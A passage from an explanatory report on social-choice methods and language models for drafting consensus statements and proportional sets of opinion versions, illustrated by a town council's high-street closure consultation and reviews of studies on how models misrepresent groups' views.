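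The calculation also becomes impractical for long texts. Even with only two possible words at each of fifty steps, there are more than a thousand trillion paths. Blair and Larson reduce the number by choosing several words at a time. The guarantee then covers only the texts that remain, and the discarded ones may be far better. They confirmed the theory on a small artificial tree with simulated preferences.

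There is no guarantee for a single statement, only the results of egalitarian search. In the earlier comparison with the Habermas Machine, beam search had the best perplexity score, at 2.87. A form of egalitarian search that looks a few words ahead before choosing the next one scored 4.18, and writing four drafts and keeping the best scored 6.35.

Beam search had much less of an advantage over the Habermas Machine in an additional test that used a different measure. Blair and Larson had Gemma 2 9B write the statements and GPT-4.1 rank six methods on each participant's behalf, then recorded the worst rank each method received for any participant. On this measure, where 6 is the worst possible, beam search averaged 5.07 and the Habermas Machine 5.40. Writing fifty complete drafts and keeping the one that best suited the least satisfied person did much better, at 3.33. A council can use this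 method without controlling how the model chooses each word.

The published statements also show that a statement can do well on the original score and still leave out some participants' views. Two of five participants broadly agreed that we live in a golden age of democracy, but the beam search's supposed consensus began, "We are not living in a golden age of democracy". The original Habermas Machine's statement was also negative. In a test with the opinions of 41 people from Bowling Green, beam search again had the best score, but its statement omitted faster internet, which the statements from both other methods included.

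### Equal empathy for two sides

Bhattacharyya, Chen and colleagues (2026) took a different approach to fairness in *Generating Place-Based Compromises Between Two Points of View*. They used 2,400 pairs of opposing views about shared places, such as parks. In each pair, one person felt safe or welcome, the other felt unsafe or excluded, and both suggested improvements. In one example, one person valued a close community and the other worried about drug use in the evenings. A compromise was for volunteers to host evening activities to keep the park busy.

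The researchers had Claude 3 Opus list both people's suggestions, find similarities and write compromises. A separate model then scored how closely each compromise matched each person's view in emotional content, and Claude revised the compromises in response to the scores. The researchers called a compromise empathically neutral if its two scores were nearly equal.

Fifty people, each playing one of the two writers, then rated compromises from 1 to 100. For every pair of views, they saw two compromises written with the scores as feedback, one written with step-by-step reasoning but no scores, and one from a single prompt. The two with feedback were the first choice in 37% and 40% of cases, the one with reasoning alone in 18%, and the one from a single prompt in 5%.

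This is encouraging evidence for revising a draft against both views, but weaker evidence for neutrality itself. Bhattacharyya and colleagues reported significance tests only against the single prompt. In their published example, the compromises with feedback are several sentences long and the others are only one, so raters may have preferred the extra detail. People playing a part may also accept concessions that the real writer would refuse.

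A more basic flaw in the neutrality measure is that it rewards equal scores even when both are low. A vague text that scores 0.2 with both sides has a gap of zero, so it counts as more neutral than one that scores 0.8 and 0.7. Bhattacharyya and colleagues want future versions to raise both scores as well as balance them. The method also assumes exactly two sides. In the high-street debate, it could balance the sixty against the thirty and ignore the ten. The researchers acknowledge that the method doesn't account for differences in power.

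### What each method protects

The methods protect different people, so a council should decide whom it is most worried about before choosing one:

| Method | Who has protection | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional veto core | Any coalition, in proportion to its size | Small groups, if there are few drafts or most favour one side |
| Nash-welfare lottery | Any coalition, on average over many draws | The one text that the draw produces |
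| Egalitarian search | The least satisfied person | If the model misjudges what that person wants |
| Empathic neutrality | Two chosen sides, equally | Any third position, and texts that suit neither side |

The veto core is the best choice for the thirty, because its guarantee applies to a single text and the council can apply it to residents' real rankings. Egalitarian search offers the ten more in principle, since one person's dissatisfaction is enough to change the text. In practice, it relies on a model's uncertain prediction of that person's views, and it gives the same power to someone who would reject any reasonable proposal. The council could combine the two methods by generating many drafts, including some written to suit the least satisfied residents, and then letting residents delete their least favourites.

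### When to refuse a compromise

With a finite set of equally likely drafts, the veto core always contains at least one draft, so a council can't use it to decide when to give up. Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues (2026), in *Where Should Society Draw the Line?*, point out that the remaining draft may be one that nobody approves of. Suppose ten people rank eleven drafts. Each person puts a different draft last, everyone puts the same bland draft second to last, and everyone approves of the other nine. Nine people approve of each of the ten better drafts, but the person who ranks it last can block it, so only the bland draft remains.

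Dong and colleagues therefore ask people which options they accept as well as how they rank them. They give three reasons to reject an option: too few people accept it, it places a disproportionate burden on a minority, or a clearly better option exists. For example, if there is at least one draft that everyone accepts, the council has no good reason to adopt a draft that some people reject.

To combine the first two reasons, they propose the approval-weighted veto core. A coalition S that rejects an option can block it if

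|S|/a > 1 − μ(S prefers)

where a is the number of people who accept the option and μ(S prefers) is the share of options that everyone in S ranks above it. This automatically excludes any option that fewer than half of the people accept. It also gives small groups slightly more power. Suppose the ten reject one of ten drafts and the other ninety residents accept it. The left side is 10/90, or 0.11. If the ten rank all nine other drafts higher, the right side is 0.10, so they can block it, which the ordinary veto core never allowed. If the thirty reject a draft that the other seventy accept, they can block it by ranking six drafts above it instead of eight.

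The drawback of this extra power is that sometimes no option passes. In the example with eleven drafts, the rule rejects them all, including ten that nine out of ten people accept. Rejecting every draft doesn't prove that people can't agree, so the group should revise the drafts and vote again.

Evidence from real preferences suggests that a council needs both tests. Dong and colleagues used 319 cases in which people ranked four AI-written answers to ethical questions and could mark any as unacceptable. In 50 cases, requiring only majority approval let through an answer that a minority could have blocked. In 52, a veto core that took account of approvals but did not require a majority let through an answer that fewer than half accepted. The study assumes that people answer honestly, but opponents of closure might reject a tolerable compromise in the hope of stopping the whole scheme.

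The council could therefore ask residents to rank the final drafts and mark each one as acceptable or not. In the earlier ratings, everyone gave closure with exemptions at least 5 out of 7. If a 5 counts as acceptance, the council should adopt that compromise over full closure, which the thirty reject. If the thirty also rejected closure with exemptions, and still preferred six of the ten drafts to it after a round of revision, publishing separate statements would be more honest.

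Separate statements are also better when a compromise wins approval only by leaving out the disputed point. "The high street should work for everyone" might satisfy all hundred residents without settling whether cars can use the street. The council should check that the compromise answers the original question before counting approvals.

The hardest case is a small group with a lot to lose. Suppose ninety residents accept a compromise without passes for disabled drivers. Under the approval-weighted rule, the other ten could block it only by ranking all nine other drafts above it, and a group of three could not block it at all. No rule that depends on how many people are on each side will reliably protect residents who can't reach the chemist without a car. The council can decide before the vote that any compromise must preserve their access, or promise them a statement of their own if it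 doesn't.

Blair and Larson, like Bhattacharyya and colleagues, recommend treating the texts their methods produce as material for discussion rather than as decisions. If separate statements are published, people can still reach an agreement later, and no single text has to satisfy everyone. The council then has to choose a set of statements that includes the views of each sizeable group, which is the aim of justified representation.

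## Choosing which versions to show

The obvious slate for the high street has three versions of about 150 words each: one for full closure, one for keeping the street open, and one compromise. Even if each is accurate, the equal space could mislead a resident who missed the consultation into thinking the three positions had similar support. Sixty people hold the first, thirty hold the second, and the third may be hardly anyone's first choice. Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025) give a starker example in *Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation*. Nine people hold one opinion and one person holds the opposite, so a slate with one equally long statement for each makes the two opinions look evenly matched.

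Printing 60, 30 and 10 beside the positions corrects the impression of how much support each has, but the format still allows for only two sides and a middle between them. The ten who want closure with access therefore have no version of their own. The sixty also get a single text, even if some want cleaner air and others want room for market stalls. The council needs a rule for deciding which views get their own version.

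### Justified representation

The rule comes from research on electing committees. If n people share a slate of k versions, a group of n/k people is large enough to deserve one version. Justified representation requires that whenever at least n/k people all approve of some statement, at least one of them approves of something on the slate. Because this applies to every such group, the people who approve of nothing on the slate can never include n/k who all approve of the same alternative.

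*Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) shows that the condition doesn't ensure a proportional slate. Suppose a slate has one version for full closure, two for keeping the street open and two for closure with access. Every resident approves of at least one version, so the slate meets the condition, but the 60% of residents who favor full closure get only one of the five versions.

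Fish and colleagues therefore propose balanced justified representation. It matches each person to one version and gives every version the same number of people, n/k rounded up or down. A slate passes if there is a matching for which nobody can find a group S, a statement a and a rating θ such that

|S| ≥ n/k, and for everyone in S, u(a) ≥ θ > u(matched version)

Here u is the person's rating of a text. A slate fails if every member of a group big enough to deserve a version rates the same statement at θ or higher, but all of them are matched to versions they rate below θ. In the lopsided slate, only twenty of the sixty can be matched to the version supporting full closure. The other forty are matched to versions they like less, and any twenty of them could demand a second version supporting closure, so the slate fails.

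Some stricter conditions add up each person's ratings across the whole slate, which can favour bland texts. Suppose two people share a slate of two statements. Each person has a specific statement that they rate 3 and the other rates 0, and there are two vague statements that both people rate 2 each. Adding up the ratings favours the vague pair, which gives each person 4 instead of 3. The balanced condition requires the two specific statements, because it is based on how well a single text represents each person. This suits versions, because each one is supposed to state a whole position.

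### How many places each camp can claim

To find a camp's guaranteed places, divide its size by n/k and round down:

| Places on the slate | People needed for each place | The 60 (full closure) | The 30 (keep open) | The 10 (closure with access) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 34 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 20 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 10 | 6 | 3 | 1 |

With three places, even the thirty are too few to claim one, so the usual set of majority, minority and compromise answers gives them more than proportionality requires. With five places, each place requires twenty people. The sixty can claim three and the thirty opponents of closure can claim one, with ten of them left over. Those ten and the ten who want access can together claim the last place. Closure with exemptions is a natural choice for it, since in the earlier ratings the thirty gave it 5 out of 7 and the ten who want access gave it 7. A compromise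 can be included this way without the council reserving a place for it.

With ten places, the split is six, three and one. The group of ten residents gets its own version, but no place is left for a wider compromise, and residents would have about 1,500 words to read. The three or six versions for full closure needn't repeat one another, because they can give different reasons. If all sixty residents who favor full closure think alike, Fish and colleagues' method allows the same statement to fill several places. The council could print it once and note how many places it fills.

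The number of places on the slate determines which groups are guaranteed a version, so the council should fix it before anyone sees the drafts. A group of three residents would need a slate of at least 34 to be guaranteed one. If the hundred are a sample of the town, groups near the threshold can also gain or lose a place by chance. With ten places, the group of ten is just large enough to be guaranteed a version, and with one fewer member it would lose that guarantee.

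### Filling the places with a model

In a committee election, voters choose from a fixed list of candidates, but here any text that someone could write is a candidate. Fish and colleagues' approach, generative social choice, uses two kinds of request to a language model. In a discriminative query, the model predicts how a particular person would rate a particular statement. In a generative query, the model is given a set of people and a number r, and has to write the statement whose r-th highest rating among those people is as high as possible. If r is 1, the model can tailor the statement to one person's views, and if r equals the size of the set, it has to make the lowest rating anyone gives as high as possible.

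For a hundred residents and five places, the procedure is:

1. Ask for the statement with the best twentieth-highest rating among everyone still unmatched.
2. Match it to the twenty people who would rate it highest, and set them aside.
3. Repeat with the remaining eighty people, then sixty, and so on until nobody is left.

If the model answers every query perfectly, the slate always satisfies the balanced condition. Suppose twenty people object because they all rate some other statement at 6 or higher and their own versions below 6. Just before the first of them was matched, all twenty were unmatched, so the model could have chosen the statement they prefer. The statement it did choose had a twentieth-highest rating at least as high, so the person matched to it must rate it at 6 or higher, which contradicts the assumption that all twenty rate their own versions below 6.

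The guarantee covers every statement that anyone could write, including those nobody has written. It depends on how many people's opinions the model can consider at once. Fish and colleagues proved that, with n people and k places, no procedure can guarantee a representative slate if the model considers only (n/k)(1 − 1/k) people at a time, which is 16 of the hundred residents when there are five places. Even with larger batches, the worst cases need an impractical number of queries, but those cases are contrived because in them, almost any set of people has a statement that only they like. If opinions have more structure, random samples are enough and their size doesn't depend on the population, so a council could use the method for a town of 20,000.

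Fish and colleagues used GPT-4o for both queries. To predict a person's rating of a statement, it read their written answers and their ratings of four other statements. Its predictions were off by an average of 0.93 points on a seven-point scale. When two real ratings differed, it put them in the right order 86.7% of the time. Writing was harder because GPT-4o struggled to work out which people could agree, although it wrote good joint statements for a given group. The researchers therefore used clustering to find groups, had the model write for several of them, and kept the statement with the best predicted ratings. A council that has asked residents to choose a position can use those choices as a good starting point for the grouping.

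### Trials with real people

In August 2024, Fish and colleagues surveyed 100 US residents about abortion and used their answers to produce five statements. Three were clearly pro-choice and one was pro-life. The fifth expressed discomfort with abortion but supported legal access in cases of special hardship. Another 100 people then rated how well each statement captured their view. The researchers matched twenty people to each statement in the way that gave the highest average rating:

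| | Procedure with queries | One GPT-4o prompt containing everyone's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating of matched statement (0 to 6) | 5.31 | 5.15 |
| "Exceptionally" or "excellently" represented | 84 | 78 |
| Less than "well" represented | 1 | 3 |
| Largest group with a shared complaint | 5 | 9 |

The matching behind the impressive figure of 84 out of 100 used the participants' own ratings, so most people were matched with a text they had already rated highly. Across all ten statements, the average rating was only 2.74. The comparison with a single prompt is more informative, and the gap in average ratings is small. A council short of time could reasonably start with one prompt, especially with a current model.

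The last row is the closest the trial came to testing the balanced condition. Twenty people would have to share a complaint to violate it, so neither slate was close to failing. The five people with a complaint about the first slate preferred a statement that called for criminalising abortion in all cases. But the researchers could check only the ten statements that people had rated, and a larger group might have preferred a statement that nobody had written.

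In an earlier trial by the same team on how far chatbots should adapt to their users, 93 of 100 Americans felt "mostly" or "perfectly" represented by a slate of five statements.

For important decisions, Fish and colleagues recommend a check that doesn't rely on the model's predictions. Participants would vote on the slate and on one another's statements, and the organiser would adopt the slate only if none of those statements revealed a violation. The council could mix some of the residents' own sentences in with the drafts and ask everyone to rate them all.

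### Dividing the words instead of the places

A slate with a fixed number of places can still be lopsided if some versions are much longer than others. Boehmer and colleagues built PROSE (Proportional Slate Engine) to divide a word limit instead. With n people and a limit of B words, a group can claim a statement of c words if it has at least c × n/B members. If the hundred residents share 500 words, each person controls five, so the sixty control 300 words, the thirty 150 and the ten 50. The organiser doesn't need to choose the number of versions.

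PROSE starts at the highest level of approval and looks for a statement that enough people support at that level, with longer statements needing more supporters. It adds the statement to the slate and sets aside the people that statement represents. When it can't find another such statement, it lowers the level and tries again. It needs only a word limit and some text from each person, whereas the earlier method relied on a detailed survey.

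Boehmer and colleagues also worked out how a model's mistakes weaken the guarantee. Let β be the largest error in a predicted rating and δ the largest shortfall in how much supporters like a generated statement. The model may also find only a share γ of the supporters it could have found, and consider only texts up to a share μ of the permitted length. The slate then rules out complaints only where

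- people are matched to a statement more than 2β + δ levels below the standard they could have had, and
- the group is at least 1/(γμ) times the normal size.

If both rating errors are one level and both shares are 0.8, the guarantee still allows people to be three levels worse off, or a group to be 50% larger than the normal quota. On a six-level scale, that is little protection. In simulations with artificial opinions, the method did much better than this worst case.

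The tests of PROSE itself used three sets of 80 drug reviews, with a limit of 160 words each, and comments from 41 people in the Bowling Green consultation, with a limit of 164. GPT-4o scored how well each person's matched statement suited them, from 1 to 6:

| Method | Birth control, even spread of ratings | Birth control, uneven spread | Obesity drug | Bowling Green |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PROSE | 3.42 | 3.87 | 3.39 | 3.54 |
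| PROSE with five statements of any length | 3.05 | 3.11 | 3.20 | 2.76 |
| Clustering, then one statement per cluster | 3.14 | 3.28 | 3.02 | 2.79 |
| One prompt with everyone's text | 2.76 | 3.10 | 2.75 | 3.06 |
| One prompt with only the topic | 2.58 | 2.77 | 3.15 | 2.54 |

PROSE came first on all four datasets, and its lead was statistically significant in 14 of the 16 comparisons. The variant limited to five statements did worse, despite using two to three times as many words, because some people's closest statement barely resembled their view. This is a good reason to let the number of versions vary.

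The model that wrote the statements also scored them, and nobody asked the reviewers or the residents of Bowling Green what they thought of them. The scoring used a different and slower prompt than the one PROSE used for its own predictions, and the two sets of predictions correlated only weakly. The weak correlation makes the test more independent, but it also means that at least one set is a poor guide to people's opinions.

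A more basic drawback of proportional length, for a group that has to decide something, is that it can leave a small minority too few words to make its case. Letting disabled drivers through takes as many words to argue for as closing the street. The ten could manage with 50 words, but two people would have only ten words. PROSE therefore seems better suited to summarizing a consultation for the public. If residents will vote on the versions, making them equally long and printing the number of supporters beside each gives every argument a fair hearing and still shows its support.

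### Paying for a place

A chatbot that answers thousands of questions a minute can't run a long procedure for each one. *For Questions of Ought, AI Could Use Some SAGE Advice* (Milli, Berker and colleagues, 2026) proposes simulation-augmented generation for this setting. When a user asks what people ought to do, the model picks a suitable reference population and asks simulated members of it the question. It then combines their answers and shows the user whom it consulted and how representative the result is.

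Consulting every simulated person would be slow, so the system has to choose a few. *Social Choice Foundations for Simulation-Augmented Generation* (Kraiczy, Milli and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of choosing ten out of a thousand. Its rule gives each person a budget of one and sets the price of a place at n/k, where n is the number of people and k is the number of places. The standard for approving a response starts high and gradually falls. As soon as the people who approve of a response can together pay n/k, the response gets a place and they pay for it.

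The rule also works with ratings from real residents. If a hundred people have one unit each to spend on five places, each place costs 20 units. Suppose first that only a rating of 7 out of 7 counts as approval. The sixty approve of texts for full closure and buy three, which uses up their budget. The thirty buy one text for keeping the street open and have 10 units left. The ten approve of closure with exemptions but have only 10 units. When ratings of 5 and 6 also count, the thirty approve of closure with exemptions too, and the two groups can buy this compromise together. It takes the fifth place, as in the quota calculation.

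Kraiczy and colleagues proved that this rule gives larger groups several places. If a group is big enough for three places, and all its members rate some unselected response at a certain level, then at least three selected responses are each rated at least that highly by someone in the group. K-means clustering doesn't guarantee this. In one of their examples, four of six people hold the same view and the other two each hold a different one. With three places, k-means gives one to each view, so two thirds of the people get a third of the places. The majority, minority and compromise menu has the same fault.

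They also calculated how many people a system has to simulate to represent a larger population approximately. The number is

(1/(2ε²)) × ln(2kN/δ)

where N is the population, δ is the risk of failure, and ε is the extra share of the population that a group needs to be sure of its places. With ten places, a 5% risk and ε at 0.1, this gives about 800 people for a town of 20,000 and 1,200 for a country of 60 million. The tolerance is generous, since a group would need 20% of the population instead of 10% to be sure of one place. The result also accepts a looser match between the group's views and the selected responses.

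To save more time, the system can predict roughly where each simulated person's answer would fall and generate only the answers it selects. Kraiczy and colleagues tested this on two simulated groups. One represented 310 Americans who had discussed the 2024 campus protests on Remesh, a consultation platform, and the other represented Reddit users who judge strangers' personal disputes. For every slate size from three to ten, their method met the proportionality condition more often than k-means or random selection. All the methods did worse as the slate grew, perhaps because smaller groups are more sensitive to prediction errors.

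These tests compared the selected answers with what the whole pool of simulated people would have said, and no human rated the answers. They are evidence that the shortcut preserves the range of opinion in the simulation, but they don't show whether the simulation resembles the public. A council with a hundred real residents can avoid relying on the simulation by running the payment rule on the residents' own ratings.

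### When a small group should get a place anyway

As with the proportional veto core, a group's claim to a place under all these rules depends on its size, not on what its members stand to lose. Kraiczy and colleagues asked simulated people whether pension fund managers should be allowed to consider ethical or political factors, even at a slight cost to returns, and about 80% agreed. With four places, a group needs 25% of the people to be guaranteed one, so the dissenters had no guaranteed place. K-means and random selection included dissenting answers, but they failed the proportionality test because this left too few places for the large group that agreed. A slate could pass the test without any sign that anyone disagreed.

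On the high street, the ten have a stronger claim than they would from their number alone. Some of them can't reach the chemist without a car, while many of the sixty would lose only some convenience if the street stayed open. Giving the ten a version adds a minute of reading for everyone else but gives the ten no extra votes, so the council can justify it more easily than a veto.

Deciding who qualifies is difficult. Traders, taxi drivers and people on the side streets could all say that closure affects them especially, and the officer who chooses among them has a lot of influence over the debate. The council could limit that influence by publishing a test before it collects opinions. It might reserve a place for people who would lose something they can't easily replace, if their case is missing from the versions chosen by quota. Under this test, the ten might not need a reserved place on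 a slate of five, because the compromise already includes exemptions for disabled drivers. They would need one if the fifth place went to a text that didn't address access.

A reserved version should be added to the proportional slate, so that it doesn't take anyone else's place, and labelled with the reason for including it and the number of people who support it. The people affected should also have a say in its wording. Since the residents with limited mobility disagree about closure, it would be better for a version written for all of them to state what they need whether or not the closure goes ahead.

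### One person choosing among several answers

*Asymptotic Universal Alignment* (Cai and Zheng, 2026) studies how much it helps to offer k answers instead of one to a person who uses a chatbot alone and can take the answer she likes best. Success is measured by the chance that a randomly chosen user likes at least one of the k answers as much as a rival answer, whatever the rival is. The highest rate any method can guarantee in general is k/(k + 1), which is 50% for one answer, 75% for three and 91% for ten.

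The reasoning starts with k + 1 answers drawn independently from the same model, one of which is the rival. Each is equally likely to be a given user's favourite, so the rival beats all the others with probability at most 1/(k + 1). Cai and Zheng proved that a model can mix its answers so that the same limit applies to every possible rival. For this limit to hold, the model must at least sometimes give any answer that is the favourite of more than 1/(k + 1) of users. Three answers are enough for the thirty, while the ten require ten answers, the same number as under the quota rule.

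Training a model to win as many one-to-one comparisons as possible removes this benefit. If 60% of users prefer closure and 40% prefer an open street, the model wins most often by always recommending closure. Ten answers from that model would all make the same recommendation, and 40% of users would still prefer an open street. Cai and Zheng, whose results are theoretical, propose training the model against several copies of itself at once, which rewards it for covering views that the copies miss.

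A menu like this suits people who can each act on their own choice. The residents share one street, so even if each of them likes something on the menu, they still have to decide together.

### Juries of reward models

Software could also make the final choice. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (Freedman, 2026) describes a jury of personalised reward models. Each model predicts one person's preferences from a weighted sum of a few shared factors, so adding a person only requires estimating their weights. The models rank a set of candidate answers, and a voting rule picks one.

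Freedman tested this with simulated people from the sixteenth, twentieth and twenty-first centuries. She set their weights on six moral values, such as care, loyalty and authority, by hand. Twenty comparisons per person were enough to predict which of two answers that person would prefer with about 86% to 91% accuracy. She then put three questions to juries of thirty simulated people and combined their rankings of the answers under four voting rules. When the jurors all came from one century, the four rules most often chose the same answer in seven of nine cases. With mixed juries, this happened on only one of the three questions. On gender equality, two rules usually chose one answer and the other two usually chose another.

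This test is small and artificial, but it points to a real problem. The choice of voting rule mattered most when the jurors disagreed, and a group that needs several versions disagrees by definition. A jury's verdict could help the council shorten a long list of drafts, but it would be a poor substitute for showing residents the alternatives. A jury also can't choose an answer that nobody has proposed, so Freedman suggests that the candidates cover the full range of reasonable views.

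*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to build a set of reward models that preserves disagreement. For every pair of answers, the share of models that score the first higher should match the share of people who prefer it. If 60 of 100 people prefer a text supporting closure to one opposing it, 60% of the models should score the supporting text higher. The method doesn't require data on who made which judgement or which group they belong to.

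### What coverage scores miss

An organiser can apply a coverage benchmark, such as the one by Poole-Dayan and colleagues, to a whole slate. If the ten don't feel represented by any text on the three-version menu, the menu covers two of three viewpoints and scores 0.67. In the weighted variant it scores 0.90, which looks excellent even though the menu leaves the ten unrepresented.

Neither score measures how many versions each viewpoint gets. The lopsided slate, with one version for the sixty and four for everyone else, covers all three viewpoints and scores 1.0 on both. A proportional slate of five that left out the access viewpoint would score only 0.67 without weighting. The council therefore needs the unweighted score to find missing views and the quotas to find an imbalance.

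The result also depends on the list of viewpoints. If the benchmark lists only "close" and "keep open", a slate can score 1.0 without mentioning accessibility. Counting the values that a text covers, as Zheng and colleagues did for health questions, requires no panel of raters. But a version can count as covering accessibility with half a sentence, and the people who depend on it may not recognise their position there.

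## Testing a version against the people it speaks for

A slate can give every camp its fair share of places and still misstate what each camp thinks. A fluent paragraph about parking and lost trade may seem right to a council officer who has never driven to the high street, but only the thirty residents who oppose closure can say whether it states their case accurately. Most research on this question compares a steered model's answers with survey answers from the people it is meant to represent.

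### Gaps that survived steering

Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, created OpinionQA, the collection of Pew survey questions that several later experiments reuse. It contains 1,498 questions from 15 polls, with the answers of 60 US groups. They put the questions to nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs, recorded the probability each model gave to each option, and scored the match with a group's real answers:

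match = 1 − WD/(N − 1)

N is the number of options. WD is the Wasserstein distance, the average number of steps people would have to move along the answer scale to turn one set of answers into the other. A perfect match scores 1.

Suppose a council asks opponents of closure how much it would harm local shops, and 40% answer "a great deal", 30% "a fair amount", 20% "not much" and 10% "not at all". A model that always answers "a great deal" is off by an average of one step out of a possible three, and scores 0.67. A model that uses no information about the group and gives each option a quarter of the probability scores 0.83. A high score therefore means little unless it is compared with the score from equal probabilities.

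To measure steerability, Santurkar and colleagues used 500 contentious questions and 22 groups. They described the group to the model through an answer to an earlier survey question, a short autobiographical statement, or an instruction to pretend to be a member. For each question they kept the result from the prompt that best matched the group, then averaged these results. This makes the models look more steerable than they would be in practice, because a council wouldn't know in advance which prompt would work best.

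Steering brought most of the models modestly closer to the groups. The improvement was usually about the same for every group, so the groups that a model had represented poorly were still represented worse than the others. OpenAI's text-davinci-003 also flattened opinion to an extreme degree, typically giving more than 99% of the probability to a single option. Its answers came close to the most common views of liberals and moderates but lost the disagreement among them. For example, it gave Joe Biden an approval rating above 99%.

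These models are long out of date, and Santurkar and colleagues left open whether multiple-choice results carry over to written text. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) suggests they carry over only partly. In seven newer models, political scores from multiple-choice and written answers correlated at 0.58 and fell on the same side of the political scale in 70.6% of cases. A council can use a survey test to spot problems with a model, but it still has to test the text it plans to publish.

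### Members of a group or outsiders imitating them

In *Large language models that replace human participants*, Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) tested whether models' written answers were closer to those of a group's members or to outsiders' imitations of them. They recruited 3,200 people and studied 16 identities defined by race, gender, age, disability, or race and gender together. Members of each group answered questions in their own words, and other participants answered as they imagined a member would. Four models from 2023, including GPT-4, were told to "speak from the perspective of" a member. The researchers collected 100 answers from each source and compared them using six measures of wording, meaning and position.

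On the question of what life is like for the group in American society, each identity had 24 comparisons (six measures for each of four models). The models' answers were significantly closer to the imitations in 23 of them for White people, 18 for people with impaired vision and 16 for non-binary people. On political questions, this was true in 15, 27 and 32 of 48 comparisons, respectively. The models' answers for women and Generation Z were also closer to the imitations in more than half of the political comparisons. There was hardly any effect when the task was to judge whether a message was toxic, because the identity made little difference to anyone's answer.

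Wang and colleagues trace the problem to the training text. Writers rarely state their identity, so a phrase such as "a blind person" often comes from a sighted writer. A model trained on such text learns what others say about the group. When asked about immigration as a person with impaired vision, GPT-4 mentioned "not being able to fully see the images of crowds at the border". A version for residents with limited mobility could similarly dwell on what it is like to use a wheelchair when those residents want to know where a taxi can drop them off.

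All four models also flattened the groups, giving less varied answers than people did on nearly every measure. In 100 answers to a question, the two GPT models tended to use only three of five possible positions. When answering as non-binary people, the models often complained that others ignored their pronouns, but missed that not all non-binary people use "they", a point members of the group raised themselves. Wang and colleagues attribute the flattening to the training objective, which rewards the most likely text.

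They tried replacing "a Black man" with a name such as Darnell Pierre, which often brought answers closer to what Black participants wrote, though names helped less for White men and women. They also tried raising the temperature, which makes the model's word choice more random. Even at 1.4, when GPT-4 was producing gibberish, its answers had a narrower range of meanings than people's.

Another objection is that using a label assumes identity explains a person's opinion. Wang and colleagues found that labels were unnecessary when the aim was only to collect a wide range of ideas. Random biographies, with details such as a cat's name and a favourite meal, produced at least as much variety. A council that wants a model to suggest overlooked positions before its survey could use such biographies.

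The study supports a firm warning against writing a version from a label. It is weaker evidence about a version built from thirty residents' statements, because the models were never given such statements. Wang and colleagues predict that newer models will keep both faults as long as developers train them on the same kind of text with the same objective.

### Correct totals and wrong groups

A council that checks only the overall result can miss very large errors. Wu and Bodhwani give an example with two groups of equal size. Suppose that they are car owners and people without cars, and that the question is whether to keep the street open:

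| | Real support | Model's prediction | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car owners | 80% | 20% | −60 points |
| People without cars | 20% | 80% | +60 points |
| Everyone | 50% | 50% | 0 |

The total is exactly right, although the model has each group backwards. Errors about small groups are easy to miss even when no errors cancel out. If a model is wrong by 60 points about the ten residents who want closure with access, and right about the other ninety, the total for all hundred is off by only six points.

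Kim, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Large Language Models Systematically Misrepresent American Climate Opinions*, found errors for different racial groups that partly cancel in the overall figure. They gave six models, including GPT-5, the age, race, gender, education, income, politics, region and religiosity of each of 978 people from a December 2024 national survey. The models answered 20 questions about climate change as each person. Overall, the models understated women's concern relative to men's by about two points. They understated it by three points among White respondents and overstated it by four among Black respondents. In the survey, White and Hispanic women were more concerned than men of the same race, but Black women were slightly less concerned than Black men. The models' answers showed women as more concerned in all three groups.

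The errors were larger for groups also defined by their politics. The models understated the concern of very conservative Black men by 19 points and overstated that of very conservative Black women by 5. They overstated the concern of very conservative Hispanic men by 10 points and understated that of very conservative Hispanic women by 14. The survey had only 105 Black and 135 Hispanic respondents, so each of these figures probably comes from only a few people. The figures are therefore better evidence that the models make such errors than of how large the errors are.

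Kim and colleagues also report that the models' answers varied 27.9% less than people's. Some of this was unavoidable, because two people with the same age, income and politics can disagree, and a model given only those facts cannot tell them apart. Five of the six models were also set to give their most likely answer every time. But the models also made the least concerned groups look more concerned and the most concerned groups look less so, which would understate real conflict in a consultation.

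### Tests of current models

Newer models do better in some of these tests, but they still make errors when they simulate a person from a short description. Bang, Kim and Min (2026), in *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, gave three models from 2026 the demographic and political profiles of people in three US surveys. The simulated Democrats and Republicans were between 1.4 and 2.2 times as far apart as the real ones. Opinions on unrelated subjects, such as climate policy and veterans' health care, were 1.6 to 4.6 times as strongly correlated among simulated respondents as among real ones. The simulated voters mostly followed the party line, while real voters often agree with their party on some issues but not others.

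The most advanced model, GPT-6.1 Sol, exaggerated most. Its answers within each party varied only 41% as much as real people's. The comparison with the other models isn't quite fair, because it answered all the questions for each person at once, with little reasoning, which may have made its answers too consistent. Still, the result gives no reason to expect that using a stronger model will be enough to solve the problem.

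Bang and colleagues tried the obvious remedies, which were to tell the models that people hold mixed views, add life stories, or raise the temperature. With Qwen3.8, one of the open models, these weakened the excess correlations mainly by making each simulated person answer more randomly. Real respondents who answered the same question ten days apart changed sides 8.1% of the time, while simulated ones asked twice changed sides 14.9% to 18.1% of the time. Results were better when each simulated person was given fixed disagreements with their party, such as being more conservative than it on climate. With adjustments to match survey totals for each party, Qwen's simulated people then changed sides 7.4% of the time. The correlations were still less accurate than those from a second sample of real people, and the method gave mixed results on GPT-6.1 Sol. The disagreements were also made up at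 random, but a council can ask the thirty where they disagree with their own camp and put their answers in the prompt.

The wording of the description can cause much of the exaggeration. *From Caricature to Collective Artifact* (2026) measured how much more warmly simulated Americans felt about their own party than about the other. With full partisan descriptions, the gap was larger than in a national election survey. Removing only the detail about partisan feeling brought the gap to the survey's level, and removing more details made it too small. A prompt that calls the thirty "angry motorists" could similarly exaggerate their version.

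Some models reproduce partisan differences well. In *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026), people judged headlines that suited their politics to be more accurate than headlines that didn't. GPT 5.2 reproduced this gap at 86% of its human size, and a Gemma model at 36%. Both made the gap too small, so models don't always exaggerate partisan differences. The organiser has to test the model they plan to use on the question the group will discuss.

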